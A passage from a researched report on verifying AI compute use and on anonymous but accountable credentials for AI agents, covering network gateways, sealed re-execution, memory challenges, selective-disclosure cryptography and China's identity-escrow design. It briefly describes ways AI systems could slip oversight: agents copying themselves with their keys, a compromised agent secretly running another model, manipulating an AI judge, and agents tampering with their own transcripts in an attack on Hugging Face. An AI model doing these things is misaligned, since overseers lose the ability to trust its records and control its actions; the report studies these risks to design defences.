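Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari summarises, estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Existing chips could take part through a software update. Ansari considers the software version achievable in the near term but says a version built into tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

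American interest in the idea comes mostly from concern about chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced AI chips subject to export controls. In December 2025, NVIDIA said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The software helps companies track their own chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. It would work as a control only if the law or the chip itself required regular responses to location checks.

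Location checks can confirm that the firm's 10,000 GPUs are all still in the declared data centre. They can't show what the chips are doing there or find unlisted chips. To find unlisted chips, a regulator needs a register that follows each chip from the factory onwards. Ansari considers such a register feasible because fewer than two dozen factories made chips of the relevant generations in 2023. Infrared images could help find an unlisted data centre, since a large one gives off a lot of heat, and electricity records could help too.

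### Recording the traffic

Rival states would have trouble agreeing on any new chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes leaving the GPUs as they are and recording everything that enters or leaves a group of servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, with Cankaya as lead author, describes a design for the recording device, a "secure gateway" at the edge of the data centre's network.

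When a user sends a prompt, a tap on the network cable hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without trying to distinguish prompts from files or software updates. The hashes travel to the verifier along an optical fibre, and a splitter sends an identical copy to the firm. By recomputing the hashes from its own record of the traffic, the firm can confirm that the verifier received only these hashes. The firm stores the traffic and a manifest of which hashes belong to which request or file.

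The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope. Each side then needs to trust only its own processors. Cankaya considers this essential because there is no accepted way to prove that a complex electronic system has no hidden flaws. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors. This leaves the layout unchanged, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect it.

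Hashing the contents of the traffic isn't enough, because a firm could hide information in the timing of packets or in the technical fields at the front of each one. The gateway therefore sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the free fields with random numbers. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could use them to carry a message. Instead, each side commits to a random number, then both open their commitments, and the gateway combines the two numbers. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number honestly.

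### Re-running samples in a sealed room

The verifier can later pick any of the hashes at random, and the firm has to produce the traffic behind them. That traffic goes into a sealed room inside the firm's own data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, which the firm, the verifier and a third party supply so that each has one it trusts. Each cluster:

- hashes the traffic and compares the result with the recorded hash;
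- puts the prompt and the reply back together;
- runs the declared model on the prompt again and compares the replies;
- checks that the model is on the approved list and that the reply shows no forbidden use.

The clusters then compare verdicts, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. Normally the verifier learns only that the sample passed. After a failure, the room can also release the hashes of the suspect data, so investigators know where to look without seeing the contents.

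Re-running a large model takes fast GPUs, which are too complex for either side to trust. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted device give the GPU the inputs but withhold the reply that the firm claims to have produced. A compromised GPU then has to do the calculation because it can't copy the claimed reply.

The re-run also has to round its numbers exactly as the original did. Cankaya argues that this is possible without serving models more slowly, given a record of the hardware and software, how the work was divided among GPUs and how many requests each GPU processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding in software for a model with 4 billion parameters, but the program isn't yet efficient.

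Judging whether a reply shows a forbidden use is harder than comparing hashes. An AI model inside the room could do it, and Cankaya mentions a protocol that lets the model answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". That limits what can leak, but somebody still has to show that a cleverly written document can't manipulate the model's answer.

The number of samples needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. If the firm has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, and Cankaya calculates that even zkLLM, the 2024 prover, might be fast enough. For a fleet of 200,000 GPUs running a 13-billion-parameter model, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the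 proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. The newest provers would need fewer GPUs for the same result.

Random checks could still miss the secret run on 100 GPUs, which might send very little across the boundary until the firm took the finished weights out. The firm's manifest lets the verifier concentrate on large files. But the gateway mainly makes it hard to remove the results of secret work, and wouldn't by itself reveal that the work was happening.

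Training also requires a larger boundary than serving. A few hundred GPUs can serve a model mostly on their own, so Cankaya would put a boundary around each such group. A training run may need one boundary around the entire cluster, or taps on the much faster cables inside it. Engineers are still testing those taps.

The gateway exists only as a simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Special-purpose hardware should be far faster, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The scheme's largest known gap is that AI replies can differ slightly from one run to the next, which leaves room for hidden information unless the re-run is exact. The scheme also requires guards and sensors to rule out other connections,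 and the firm must store its customers' prompts for as long as the verifier may ask about them.

### Testing machines that are supposed to be idle

If the firm claims that 100 GPUs are idle, the verifier can test the claim with a memory challenge. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data that can't be compressed, then requests randomly chosen pieces. If the server is using that memory for something else, it has to fetch the pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer. Reading a server's own memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, compared with 1 to 2 for another server's memory and up to 6 for a very fast disk.

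According to Cankaya, filling the working memory of a few hundred GPUs takes tens of minutes, and filling their disks takes hours. The challenge therefore suits occasional checks or a complete wipe between jobs. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's, which a verifier would need to do in a data centre full of fast connections.

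A related method keeps the GPU's processors busy. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) studied tests for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. The verifier sends a fresh puzzle and times the answer. A GPU that is secretly training has less capacity left, so its answer comes late. Some puzzles require many parallel calculations, and others require a long chain of steps that extra hardware cannot shorten.

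The most relevant puzzle asks for the product of two random matrices, because more than 90% of the operations in a language model are matrix multiplications. The verifier can check the answer with little computation, using a method like Freivalds' check. Monfared and colleagues report that delays can reveal meaningful patterns of use, but they present the tests as indicators rather than proof. The puzzles also use electricity and compete with legitimate work, so they make most sense for GPUs that the firm says are idle.

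Measuring power use doesn't slow the firm's computing, and data centres already do it. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP and used around 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures that Ansari cites. That is an average of 150 kilowatts. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs would draw around 10 megawatts if each GPU, with its share of the server and cooling, used about one kilowatt. A secret run like BLOOM's would be about 1.5% of that total, which ordinary changes in load could easily hide. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

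Software that combines power, network and processor readings does better. The 95% accuracy mentioned earlier came from tests with ten kinds of AI model. Suppose the software examines 10,000 jobs that customers have declared as something other than AI training, and 100 of them are actually training. If it is right about 95% of each group, it will flag 95 of the hidden training runs and 495 innocent jobs, so about five out of six flagged jobs will be innocent. Such readings are useful for choosing where to look more closely, but they are too unreliable to justify a penalty, and each closer look at an innocent customer takes away some of that customer's privacy.

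### How ready the tools are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a four-point scale. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one. The main ratings are:

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, workload classification with cooperative customers, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection, cloud companies refusing service, export controls, reporting under compute thresholds |
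| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, software location checks, chip registers, attestation with existing commercial hardware |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, attesting whole AI workloads, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches in hardware, licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign, limits on connections built into chips |

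Ansari then asked which mechanisms suit which kind of rule. A government regulating companies on its own territory can rely mostly on tools that are deployable now or soon. A treaty among many states would most need six mechanisms: on-chip counting, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection and control of the chip supply chain. The first four still need research and development.

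These ratings are Ansari's own judgement of the published literature, made without consulting a panel of experts. At least one reason behind them is out of date. Ansari marks down attestation partly because confidential computing could not yet cover several GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid ran it on eight this year. The list also has no separate entry for network taps with sealed re-execution, which might be quicker to deploy than new chips. Neither point changes the overall pattern much, since a training cluster has far more than eight GPUs and nobody has built the gateway.

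The schedule may matter more than the ratings. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread enough. A programme started now would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034. Governments can insist on such mechanisms only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari's estimates of when that leverage might end range from about 2032 to about 2036.

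## Credentials that let an agent prove it is authorised without naming its owner

Chips that enforce limits may not be widespread until the 2030s, but the agent rule needs no new hardware. A server company can already ask an agent for a credential before renting it a machine. The company would ordinarily ask for the owner's name and keep it on file. A selective-disclosure credential is a signed digital statement from which the holder can show some facts and withhold others. An agent can use one to prove that it has an accountable operator without revealing who that is.

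Suppose a research firm's agent tries to rent GPUs for $180. The server company needs to know that the agent's operator holds a valid licence, that the order is within the agent's spending limit, and that nobody has revoked the credential. It needs the firm's name only if the agent later causes harm, and identifying the firm then requires an additional mechanism.

### Issuing a licence and tying it to a key

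*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) describes the three roles common to most identity systems. An issuer (here, a licensing authority) signs the credential, a holder (the firm) keeps it, and a verifier (the server company) checks it.

The authority checks the firm's identity once, much as a bank would. It then signs a credential that contains the firm's name, its licence number, the class of licence, an expiry date and the firm's public key.

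The credential includes the holder's public key because files are easy to copy. In *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials*, Buldini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) list an attacker who steals a credential, or gets one from a cooperative holder, as one of the main threats. To guard against this, the verifier sends a nonce and the holder signs it with the matching private key. Someone who has only the credential can't produce that signature.

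An agent's private key is harder to protect than a person's. A person's phone can hold the key in a secure chip that never releases it, but an agent on a rented server usually keeps its key in ordinary software. Anyone who copies the agent also copies the key, and if the agent copies itself, the copy has the same authority. Keeping the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that signs only for attested software would prevent the key from being copied with the agent.

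### Salted hashes

The simplest kind of selective disclosure is SD-JWT, a format from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The authority commits to each fact by hashing it with a random number, called a salt. It signs the list of hashes and gives the firm the signed list, the facts and the salts.

The firm's agent proves the licence's class and expiry date by sending the signed list, those two facts and their salts. The server company hashes each fact with its salt, checks that both hashes are in the list and verifies the authority's signature. The firm's name stays hidden because it appears in the list only as a hash.

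This takes only hashes and an ordinary signature, which almost any software can handle. However, Buldini and colleagues point out that the list reveals how many facts the credential contains, which can hint at what the hidden ones are. They replace the list with a cryptographic accumulator, a single value of fixed length, and give the holder a short piece of evidence for each fact. The message to the verifier is then 93% smaller than with SD-JWT when the holder discloses one fact out of 100, and 27% smaller when the holder discloses them all.

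Neither version is unlinkable, because the agent shows the same signed list, or the same accumulator value, every time. If it rents from one company on Monday and another on Friday, the two companies can compare records and see that they had the same customer. The authority can then identify that customer, because it knows which list it gave to whom. Biometric Update's *Google researchers build zero knowledge proof scheme with mdocs* describes the same risk for mdoc, the format used for mobile driving licences.

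As a common workaround, the authority issues, say, 50 copies with different salts and keys, and the holder uses each copy once, so companies can't link the uses by comparing copies. The authority can still recognise every copy, so it could trace the firm's activity if it obtained the companies' records.

### Signatures that look different each time

BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, solve this problem because the holder never shows the signature itself. The authority combines all the facts into one number C. It has a secret key x, picks a random number e, and finds the number A for which

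A^(x+e) = C

The pair (A, e) is the signature. Here is a toy version using only remainders after division by 23, with C = 9, x = 3 and e = 4. A is 13, because 13^7 leaves a remainder of 9.

For each presentation, the agent picks a fresh random number r and shows two new numbers:

P = A^r
Q = C^r / P^e

If the signature is genuine, Q always equals P^x. With r = 2, the agent shows P = 8 and Q = 6, and 8³ leaves a remainder of 6. With r = 5, it shows P = 4 and Q = 18, and 4³ leaves a remainder of 18. Both pairs pass, but neither contains the 13. Since r is random, either pair could equally have come from another firm's credential.

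The server company doesn't know that x is 3, but real BBS signatures use a special kind of elliptic curve on which anyone can check the relation between P and Q with the authority's public key. The agent also gives a zero-knowledge proof that it built Q from a C containing the facts it disclosed. *VeilFL* (2026), a design for anonymous participants in machine learning, uses BBS in this way and keeps (A, e) secret because verifiers could otherwise compare this fixed value.

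The agent can also prove something about a fact without disclosing the fact itself. Suppose its credential contains a hidden limit of $500 per order. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how to prove that a hidden number is in a permitted range by writing it in binary. For a $180 order, that number is the limit minus the price, 500 − 180 = 320, which is 101000000 in binary. The agent proves that each of the nine digits is 0 or 1, and that together they represent the hidden limit minus 180. For a $600 order, the difference would be −100. In the finite field that the proof uses, −100 wraps round to an enormous number that doesn't fit into nine binary digits, so the proof fails.

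*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) reported that a proof with BBS+, an older variant of BBS, took about 14.7 milliseconds to generate and 13.8 to verify. Verifying a plain signature took 97 microseconds, about 142 times less. At those speeds, one processor could check roughly 72 BBS+ proofs or about 10,000 plain signatures a second. The difference would be unnoticeable to someone renting a server, but it would cause noticeable delays or require more processors on a busy website that checked every request.

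### Proofs about documents that already exist

BBS requires issuers to adopt a new kind of signature. Using it on phones would also require updating every phone's secure chip and operating system, according to Biometric Update. Google's Longfellow, by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, works with documents signed with ECDSA, a common signature scheme that phones already support.

The agent gives the server company a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a document with a valid signature from the authority, that the document grants the right class of licence and has not expired, and that the agent has just signed the company's nonce with the key named in the document. The company sees neither the document nor the key. Each proof uses new randomness, so the company cannot tell from the proofs whether two of them came from the same document.

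eid-privacy's *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025) gives times of 1.17 seconds to generate a proof for an mdoc and 0.68 seconds to verify it on a Pixel 6 phone. A server would be faster. Slides shown at an IETF meeting give 23.4 milliseconds for verifying a proof about ECDSA signatures on a recent Mac, which they describe as close to BBS. Longfellow is quick partly because it uses sumcheck, the method behind many of the provers for large language models. Microsoft's Crescent, a rival system, needs some preparation for each credential. On a workstation, this took 20 seconds and 593 MB for an SD-JWT, and 140 seconds and 1.1 GB for a mobile driving licence.

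Researchers have scrutinised the mathematics behind BBS for two decades, while Longfellow's proof system for identity documents dates from 2024. In September 2025, Google's project page, *Longfellow ZK*, listed two independent security reviews as in progress.

### From the firm to its agent

So far the agent has used the firm's credential as if the agent were the firm. Most agents work this way today, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. A service often can't tell whether a person or their agent is acting. The paper recommends giving the agent its own identity and an explicit grant of authority.

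In the example, the firm would sign a grant that includes the agent's public key, lets the agent rent servers for up to $500 per order, and expires on Friday. If the agent passes some of the work to a second agent, the first agent signs a narrower grant, perhaps for $200 until Wednesday. The verifier checks the whole chain and rejects any grant that exceeds the one before it. Zhou applies this rule to the models an agent may use, its rate of requests and its level of access. Each grant must also allow fewer further handovers than the one before, so a chain can't continue forever.

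An ordinary chain of grants doesn't keep the firm anonymous. The server company needs the firm's public key to check the first grant, and a key that appears in every order identifies a customer almost as well as a name does. The authority could instead issue a separate anonymous credential to each agent, but it would then have a list of all the firm's agents.

*PCC* (2026) proposes anonymous credentials that holders can themselves delegate. The last agent in a chain of delegations proves that the chain is valid and leads back to a trusted issuer, and that the agent's authority stays within every restriction along the way. The proof contains no identifier for the particular credential. This is what the agent rule needs, but the design appeared only in November 2026, and its security proofs don't show how well it would work in a large system.

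Writing sensible grants is also a practical problem. South expects users to face thousands of permission requests and approve many without thinking. Broader grants would mean fewer requests but would give each agent more authority than its task requires.

An agent may also acquire new abilities after somebody has approved it. In one of Zhou's examples, an agent certified to write and test code installs a web browser, and under existing systems its certificate remains valid. Zhou's certificate includes a hash of the agent's complete list of tools, so adding a tool makes the check fail until a person or organisation approves the change. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only a public description, so the supplier could change the code unnoticed.

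### Revoking a credential nobody can recognise

A verifier usually checks whether a credential has been revoked by looking up its serial number on a list of revoked credentials. This doesn't work for an anonymous credential, because revealing a serial number would let verifiers link all the credential's uses.

The easiest way to revoke credentials is to issue ones that last only a few days and refuse to renew them. This works well for the grant from the firm to its agent, since the firm can sign a new one whenever it likes. For the licence, the authority could publish a daily Merkle root of all valid credentials. The agent then proves in zero knowledge that its credential is in that day's tree.

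Both methods involve a delay. If the authority revokes a licence just after publishing the day's root, the agent can keep renting servers until the next root comes out. Shorter intervals reduce the risk but require agents to fetch new evidence more often. If the authority saw a firm fetch its evidence just before every order, it could start to guess which orders were the firm's, so agents should fetch evidence on a regular schedule.

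### Limiting the total

A limit of $500 per order doesn't stop an agent from placing a hundred orders. Capping the total is harder when the server companies can't tell which orders came from the same agent.

Privacy Pass, an IETF standard, lets an agent prove it is authorised with single-use tokens that don't identify its owner. The agent picks a random 32-byte number and disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised number without learning the original. The agent then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. A website accepts each number once. If the issuer gives every user 100 tokens an hour, nobody can make more than 100 requests an hour, and neither the issuer nor the website can tell which user made which request. Cloudflare proposes that AI companies vouch for their own users when the users' agents collect tokens.

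In Cloudflare's tests of the most widely used version, the server took 2.69 milliseconds to issue a token and 37 microseconds to check one. The total computing time grows with every token issued. Using the same token at two websites would link the visits, and an issuer can't cancel tokens it has already handed out.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace a stack of tokens with one credential that its holder can use a fixed number of times. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, Apple, 2026) specifies a design in which no use can be linked to another or to the issuing of the credential. In Cloudflare's tests, the server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 tokens using the faster of the older methods tested. Checking each ARC use took 0.74 milliseconds, which was longer than with Privacy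 Pass.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) suit a spending limit better because they keep a hidden balance. Suppose the firm's agent starts with $500. To place its $180 order, it proves that the balance is large enough, and the server returns a new credential worth $320 without seeing either balance. An order for $350 would then fail. The agent has to wait for each new credential before it can order again, so it can't spend the same balance twice by ordering from two companies at once. The server can also revoke the agent's authority by not returning a credential. Each exchange took the agent about 2.2 milliseconds and the server 1.8.

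Checking an ARC or ACT credential requires the issuer's private key, which is a serious drawback for government use. This is fine for Cloudflare, which can issue credentials and check them for the websites it protects. But a licensing authority would have to give its key to every server company, any of which could then create licences. Cloudflare mentions less efficient versions that anyone can check with a public key, and suggests BBS as a possible basis for them.

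### Capping how many agents one person can run

These limits all fail if one person can collect a hundred credentials. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, assume that an attacker can copy an AI model at almost no cost and register each copy as a separate agent. They propose tying every agent to a responsible person through a time-limited grant. That makes someone accountable for each agent, but capping the number of agents per person also requires a way to count them without identifying the person.

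Personhood credentials would let an agent prove it is authorised without naming its owner. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed them in a 2024 paper as a way for people to prove online that they are human without identifying themselves. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and services can't link its uses or trace them to the person.

A cap of five agents could work like this. The credential contains a secret number s that only its holder knows. Each agent computes a tag:

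tag = F(s, c, i)

F is a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know s. The public label c could be "server rental, December 2026", and i is a whole number from 1 to 5. The agent shows the tag and proves in zero knowledge that it used a certified s and a permitted i. Five agents with the same s and different values of i produce five tags that look unrelated. A sixth has to reuse a value of i, so its tag matches one of the first five. In January the label changes, and all five values can be used again.

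If each server company chose its own label, a person could run five agents at every company. To enforce a single cap across the whole market, the companies would have to use the same label and share a list of tags. The list would contain no names, but if an agent used one tag all month, the companies could link its orders from that month.

The cap is only as reliable as the issuer's check that nobody enrols twice. A government with a population register can do this fairly well. If several issuers take part, a person may be able to get a credential from each. People could also sell their credentials. Because the agent rule accepts any accountable legal person, one human can also get around the cap by registering many companies.

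### What is in use at the end of 2026

The largest official programme is the EU's digital identity wallet, a phone app for storing and presenting credentials. Each member state must offer one by 24 December 2026. Banks, telecoms companies and several other kinds of business must accept it a year later, according to Mondaq's *The European Digital Identity Wallet Now Has A Timetable*. The law also allows companies to hold wallets, as Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains, so the research firm in the example could in principle have one.

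Most countries will miss the deadline. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) put the number at 24 of 27. In early December, a Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said that practically no country would meet it. Romania plans to release a test version on 22 December to satisfy the law and open its wallet to the public on 14 January, according to Biometric Update's *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet*. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reports that the European Commission's online register still listed no national wallet as certified in November, and that one industry expert thought meeting all the certification requirements could take until late 2027.

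The wallet would only partly help with the agent rule. A business that isn't registered in a member state can't sign up to check wallets, which excludes some foreign server companies. Using the wallet is voluntary, and the law forbids disadvantaging people who decline it, so server companies would also need to accept other proof. The wallet's standard formats, SD-JWT and mdoc, support selective disclosure but not unlinkability.

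Technical standards for the unlinkable methods are less advanced. BBS has some industry implementations, and *Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (2026) reports work on it at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF). The IRTF draft switched from BBS+ to the simpler BBS after new security proofs. Google has built Longfellow into Google Wallet, as Longfellow's inventors discussed on the Zero Knowledge podcast. Privacy Pass is by far the most widely used of these tools. Cloudflare has used it since 2019 and now handles billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post. ARC and ACT are still drafts, but Cloudflare has a public demonstration of ACT in which an agent spends three credits at an imaginary pizzeria.

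| Credential | Can two companies link its uses? | Can they do so with the issuer's help? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-JWT or mdoc, reused | Yes | Yes | Standard formats for the EU wallet |
| SD-JWT or mdoc, single-use copies | No | Yes | Possible with the same formats |
| BBS | No | No | Draft standard, some industry use |
| Longfellow | No | No | In Google Wallet |
| Privacy Pass | No | No | Standard, in wide use |
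| ARC and ACT | No | No | Drafts and demonstrations |

The table covers only the cryptography. If only ten firms hold the class of licence that an agent discloses, the server company knows that the operator is one of those ten.

Most standards written specifically for agents put identification ahead of anonymity. Web Bot Auth lets a website verify which company's platform an agent runs on, and Cloudflare argues against extending it to individual users. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has the user sign a statement of what the agent may buy. Visa followed in October with a protocol that helps shops recognise approved agents. Hiding the owner's name adds little privacy if the agent then pays with the owner's card, since the card company can link every order to the cardholder. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for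 comments on a concept paper about agent identity. The paper focuses on agents inside organisations, where the employer already knows whose agent it is.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an IETF draft from April 2026, proposes combining Privacy Pass with ARC so that agents can access websites anonymously while proving they are authorised and staying within a limit. According to the draft, websites using this scheme could not keep lists of welcome or banned agents, or audit what any one agent does.

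### Lent credentials and unchecked doors

Binding a credential to a key prevents simple copying, but a licensed firm can still lend its authority. An unlicensed agent forwards the server company's nonce to the firm, the firm returns a valid proof, and the agent passes it to the server company. Putting the key in secure hardware doesn't help, because the key never has to leave the firm. With linkable credentials, someone might notice one licence being used to rent machines in forty places. Unlinkable credentials hide that pattern, so for this rule they need a built-in cap on use, which limits how much a firm can lend or a thief can steal.

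A valid credential also doesn't show how the agent will behave. Zhou notes that a compromised agent can secretly run a different model, sign the output and pass every identity check. Zhou proposes repeating some of the agent's work with the declared model and comparing the answers. If 50 random prompts all pass, the verifier can be 99% confident that the agent's answers would fail the comparison on at most about 9% of similar prompts. But the verifier has to see those prompts, and an agent running the declared model can still use a rented server to do harm.

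A credential restricts an agent only where someone asks for it. South warns that agents which click through web pages in a browser, as a person would, bypass the controls services place on automated access. An agent without a credential could also look for a server company that doesn't check, or use a stolen customer account.

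## Tracing an anonymous agent to a responsible person

Suppose the machine that the research firm's agent rented for $180 is used to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital's logs contain the machine's network address, and the server company has a record of the order and the credential proof that came with it. If the credential was unlinkable, the company can prove that some licensed firm's agent rented the machine, but neither the company nor the licensing authority can tell which firm, so a court would have no defendant.

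*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that legal accountability needs two links, one from the harmful action to a particular agent and one from that agent to a legal person. Monitoring, reputation scores and preventive controls are useful, but none can replace these links. Monitoring can reveal the damage an anonymous agent does and still leave nobody to sue, a bad reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and some harm will always get past preventive controls.

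Linking an action to an agent depends on records. A service can ask the agent for a signed proof once per session, with every call, or with every message. More frequent proofs make better evidence, but they give the service a fuller history of what the agent did. The service should keep these records itself, since some agents in the July attack on Hugging Face tampered with their own transcripts.

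The link from agent to person is often missing today. South gives the example of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, which has let any program register with a server and receive credentials. This creates large numbers of anonymous clients. The server can recognise such a client when it returns but can't identify who runs it. Government services have a related problem. A World Bank assessment, reported in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, rated existing infrastructure "strong" at authenticating the person who approves an action, but only "partial" at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts.

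Full anonymity permanently removes the link between an agent and the person responsible for it. Identity escrow keeps the link, but only designated bodies can use it to trace a pseudonym to a person, and only under set conditions.

### How China's system binds an agent to its owner

Yifan He and colleagues describe China's national agent-identity layer, which is an identity-escrow system. Yifan He runs Red Date Technology, which co-developed the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The other three authors work for state bodies involved in the project.

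The system divides what it knows between two of these bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who the owner is. The State Information Center (SIC), which belongs to the national economic planning agency, knows which agents the owner has. Take Chen, an invented self-employed programmer who wants to bind an agent to herself:

1. Chen opens SIC's application, which sends her to the ministry's identity app. The ministry checks her identity, including her face.
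2. The ministry tells SIC that she is a real person and gives it a reference number, R. SIC always gets the same R for Chen, but any other organisation would get a different number. SIC issues her a digital identifier without learning her name.
3. Chen installs SIC's connector, a piece of MCP software, on her own computer. Her agent has a key pair, and the private key never leaves the agent.
4. SIC records the agent's public key alongside R and signs a credential that ties the key to Chen's identifier. The credential contains neither R nor her name.
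5. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

If Chen adds another agent, she registers a new key but doesn't repeat the face check. For companies, an official register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, it creates a fresh proof from its credential. The service checks that a verified person stands behind the agent and keeps the proof. Each party then has only part of the picture:

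| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Chen's identity and R | Anything about her agents |
| SIC | R, her identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her identity |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | R and her identity |
| The service | The agent's address and its signed calls | R, her identifier and her identity |

This protects the owner's name, but the agent uses the same address everywhere, so services that pool their records can link its activity. They may even guess the owner if, say, the agent books all of one household's appointments.

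### How a trace works

Suppose Chen's agent defrauds an online shop. The shop gives investigators its record of the call, which contains the agent's address. A legal authority then orders SIC to hand over the reference for that agent, and SIC returns R. The authority orders the ministry to look up R, and the ministry returns Chen's name. Even during the trace, neither SIC nor the ministry sees both the agent's address and Chen's name.

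The shop can't do any of this itself. He et al. accept this limitation because if victims could unmask an owner, so could companies that wanted to exploit the owner's identity.

The trace reliably finds the person who bound the agent, but that may not be the person responsible. Fraudsters already buy verified accounts from people willing to lend their names, and here one face check lets a person bind any number of agents. Also, if Chen's agent starts helper agents that use the same connector, they share its key, so nobody can tell from a signature which of them acted.

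A trace can also expose more than the case requires. SIC files all of Chen's agents under R, so an authority that has matched R to her name needs only one more order to get the full list. An authority could also use the same records in reverse, starting with a person it is already interested in and finding all of that person's agents. Giving each agent a separate reference would prevent SIC from compiling such a list, but would make it harder to revoke all of one owner's agents at once.

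### Two agencies under one state

No cryptographic barrier keeps the two halves apart. The ministry and SIC have separate mandates and management, but both belong to the Chinese state, which can compel both. The software would not block an improper order that is formally valid, and no technical measure prevents the state from combining the records in bulk.

He and colleagues argue that dividing the knowledge between institutions at least makes compelled traces visible, because each trace leaves paperwork in two places. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because, by their own account, nobody can currently combine the two agencies' logs to reconstruct a complete trace, and the system doesn't notify the person traced.

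The two sides also share a contractor. According to the project slides *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024), Red Date built an earlier identity system with Anicert, a wholly owned subsidiary of the Ministry of Public Security. This is a reason not to assume that the two halves of the new system are independent, though it is not evidence that data crosses between them.

SIC can also revoke the credentials of all of one person's agents without knowing who that person is. Services would then reject the agents at their next call. SIC is supposed to act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency, but He and colleagues have not settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal.

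The division still keeps names away from server companies, which under ordinary identity checks would each keep a file of names that they could leak or sell. It also prevents an insider or thief who gets into only one of the agencies from connecting agents to people.

Outsiders can't reproduce or inspect the system, which limits independent criticism, and the most useful statement of the case against it comes from its builders. They write that, on a hostile reading, the design amounts to "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that binding is voluntary under present law, that companies never see identities and that neither agency can trace anyone alone. They also say that identity escrow is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the tracing authority. Their defence of the system therefore depends on whether this is true of China,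 but they decline to judge that, and as employees of Chinese state bodies they could hardly do otherwise.

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system was built, in internal testing and due to launch publicly in the third quarter. It is unclear whether it did. Several other Chinese schemes that were in the news in those months are easy to confuse with it. More than 2,000 agents received identity codes in July under a new set of national standards, according to Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*. Ma (2026) reports in *Beijing Signal · 29 June 2026 · The Agent’s Architecture* that the code standard is voluntary guidance for now but will become mandatory. In September, a separate agent-identity network began a trial in Xiamen after an earlier one in Beijing, according to 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).

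In November, eleven Chinese government bodies issued rules for a national blockchain-based digital identity system. The rules take effect in March 2027 and encourage using the system to identify AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027*. Registration is voluntary, and the police ministry again verifies individuals. IT之家's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》，2027 年 3 月 1 日起施行* (2026) adds that services may not use verification records to profile people for marketing. That rule restrains companies, and the SIC design is also strongest against companies.

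### Three of five key holders

Unlike China's system, which restricts tracing administratively, threshold cryptography restricts it mathematically. It splits a tracing key among n holders so that any t of them can use it together, but fewer than t can't.

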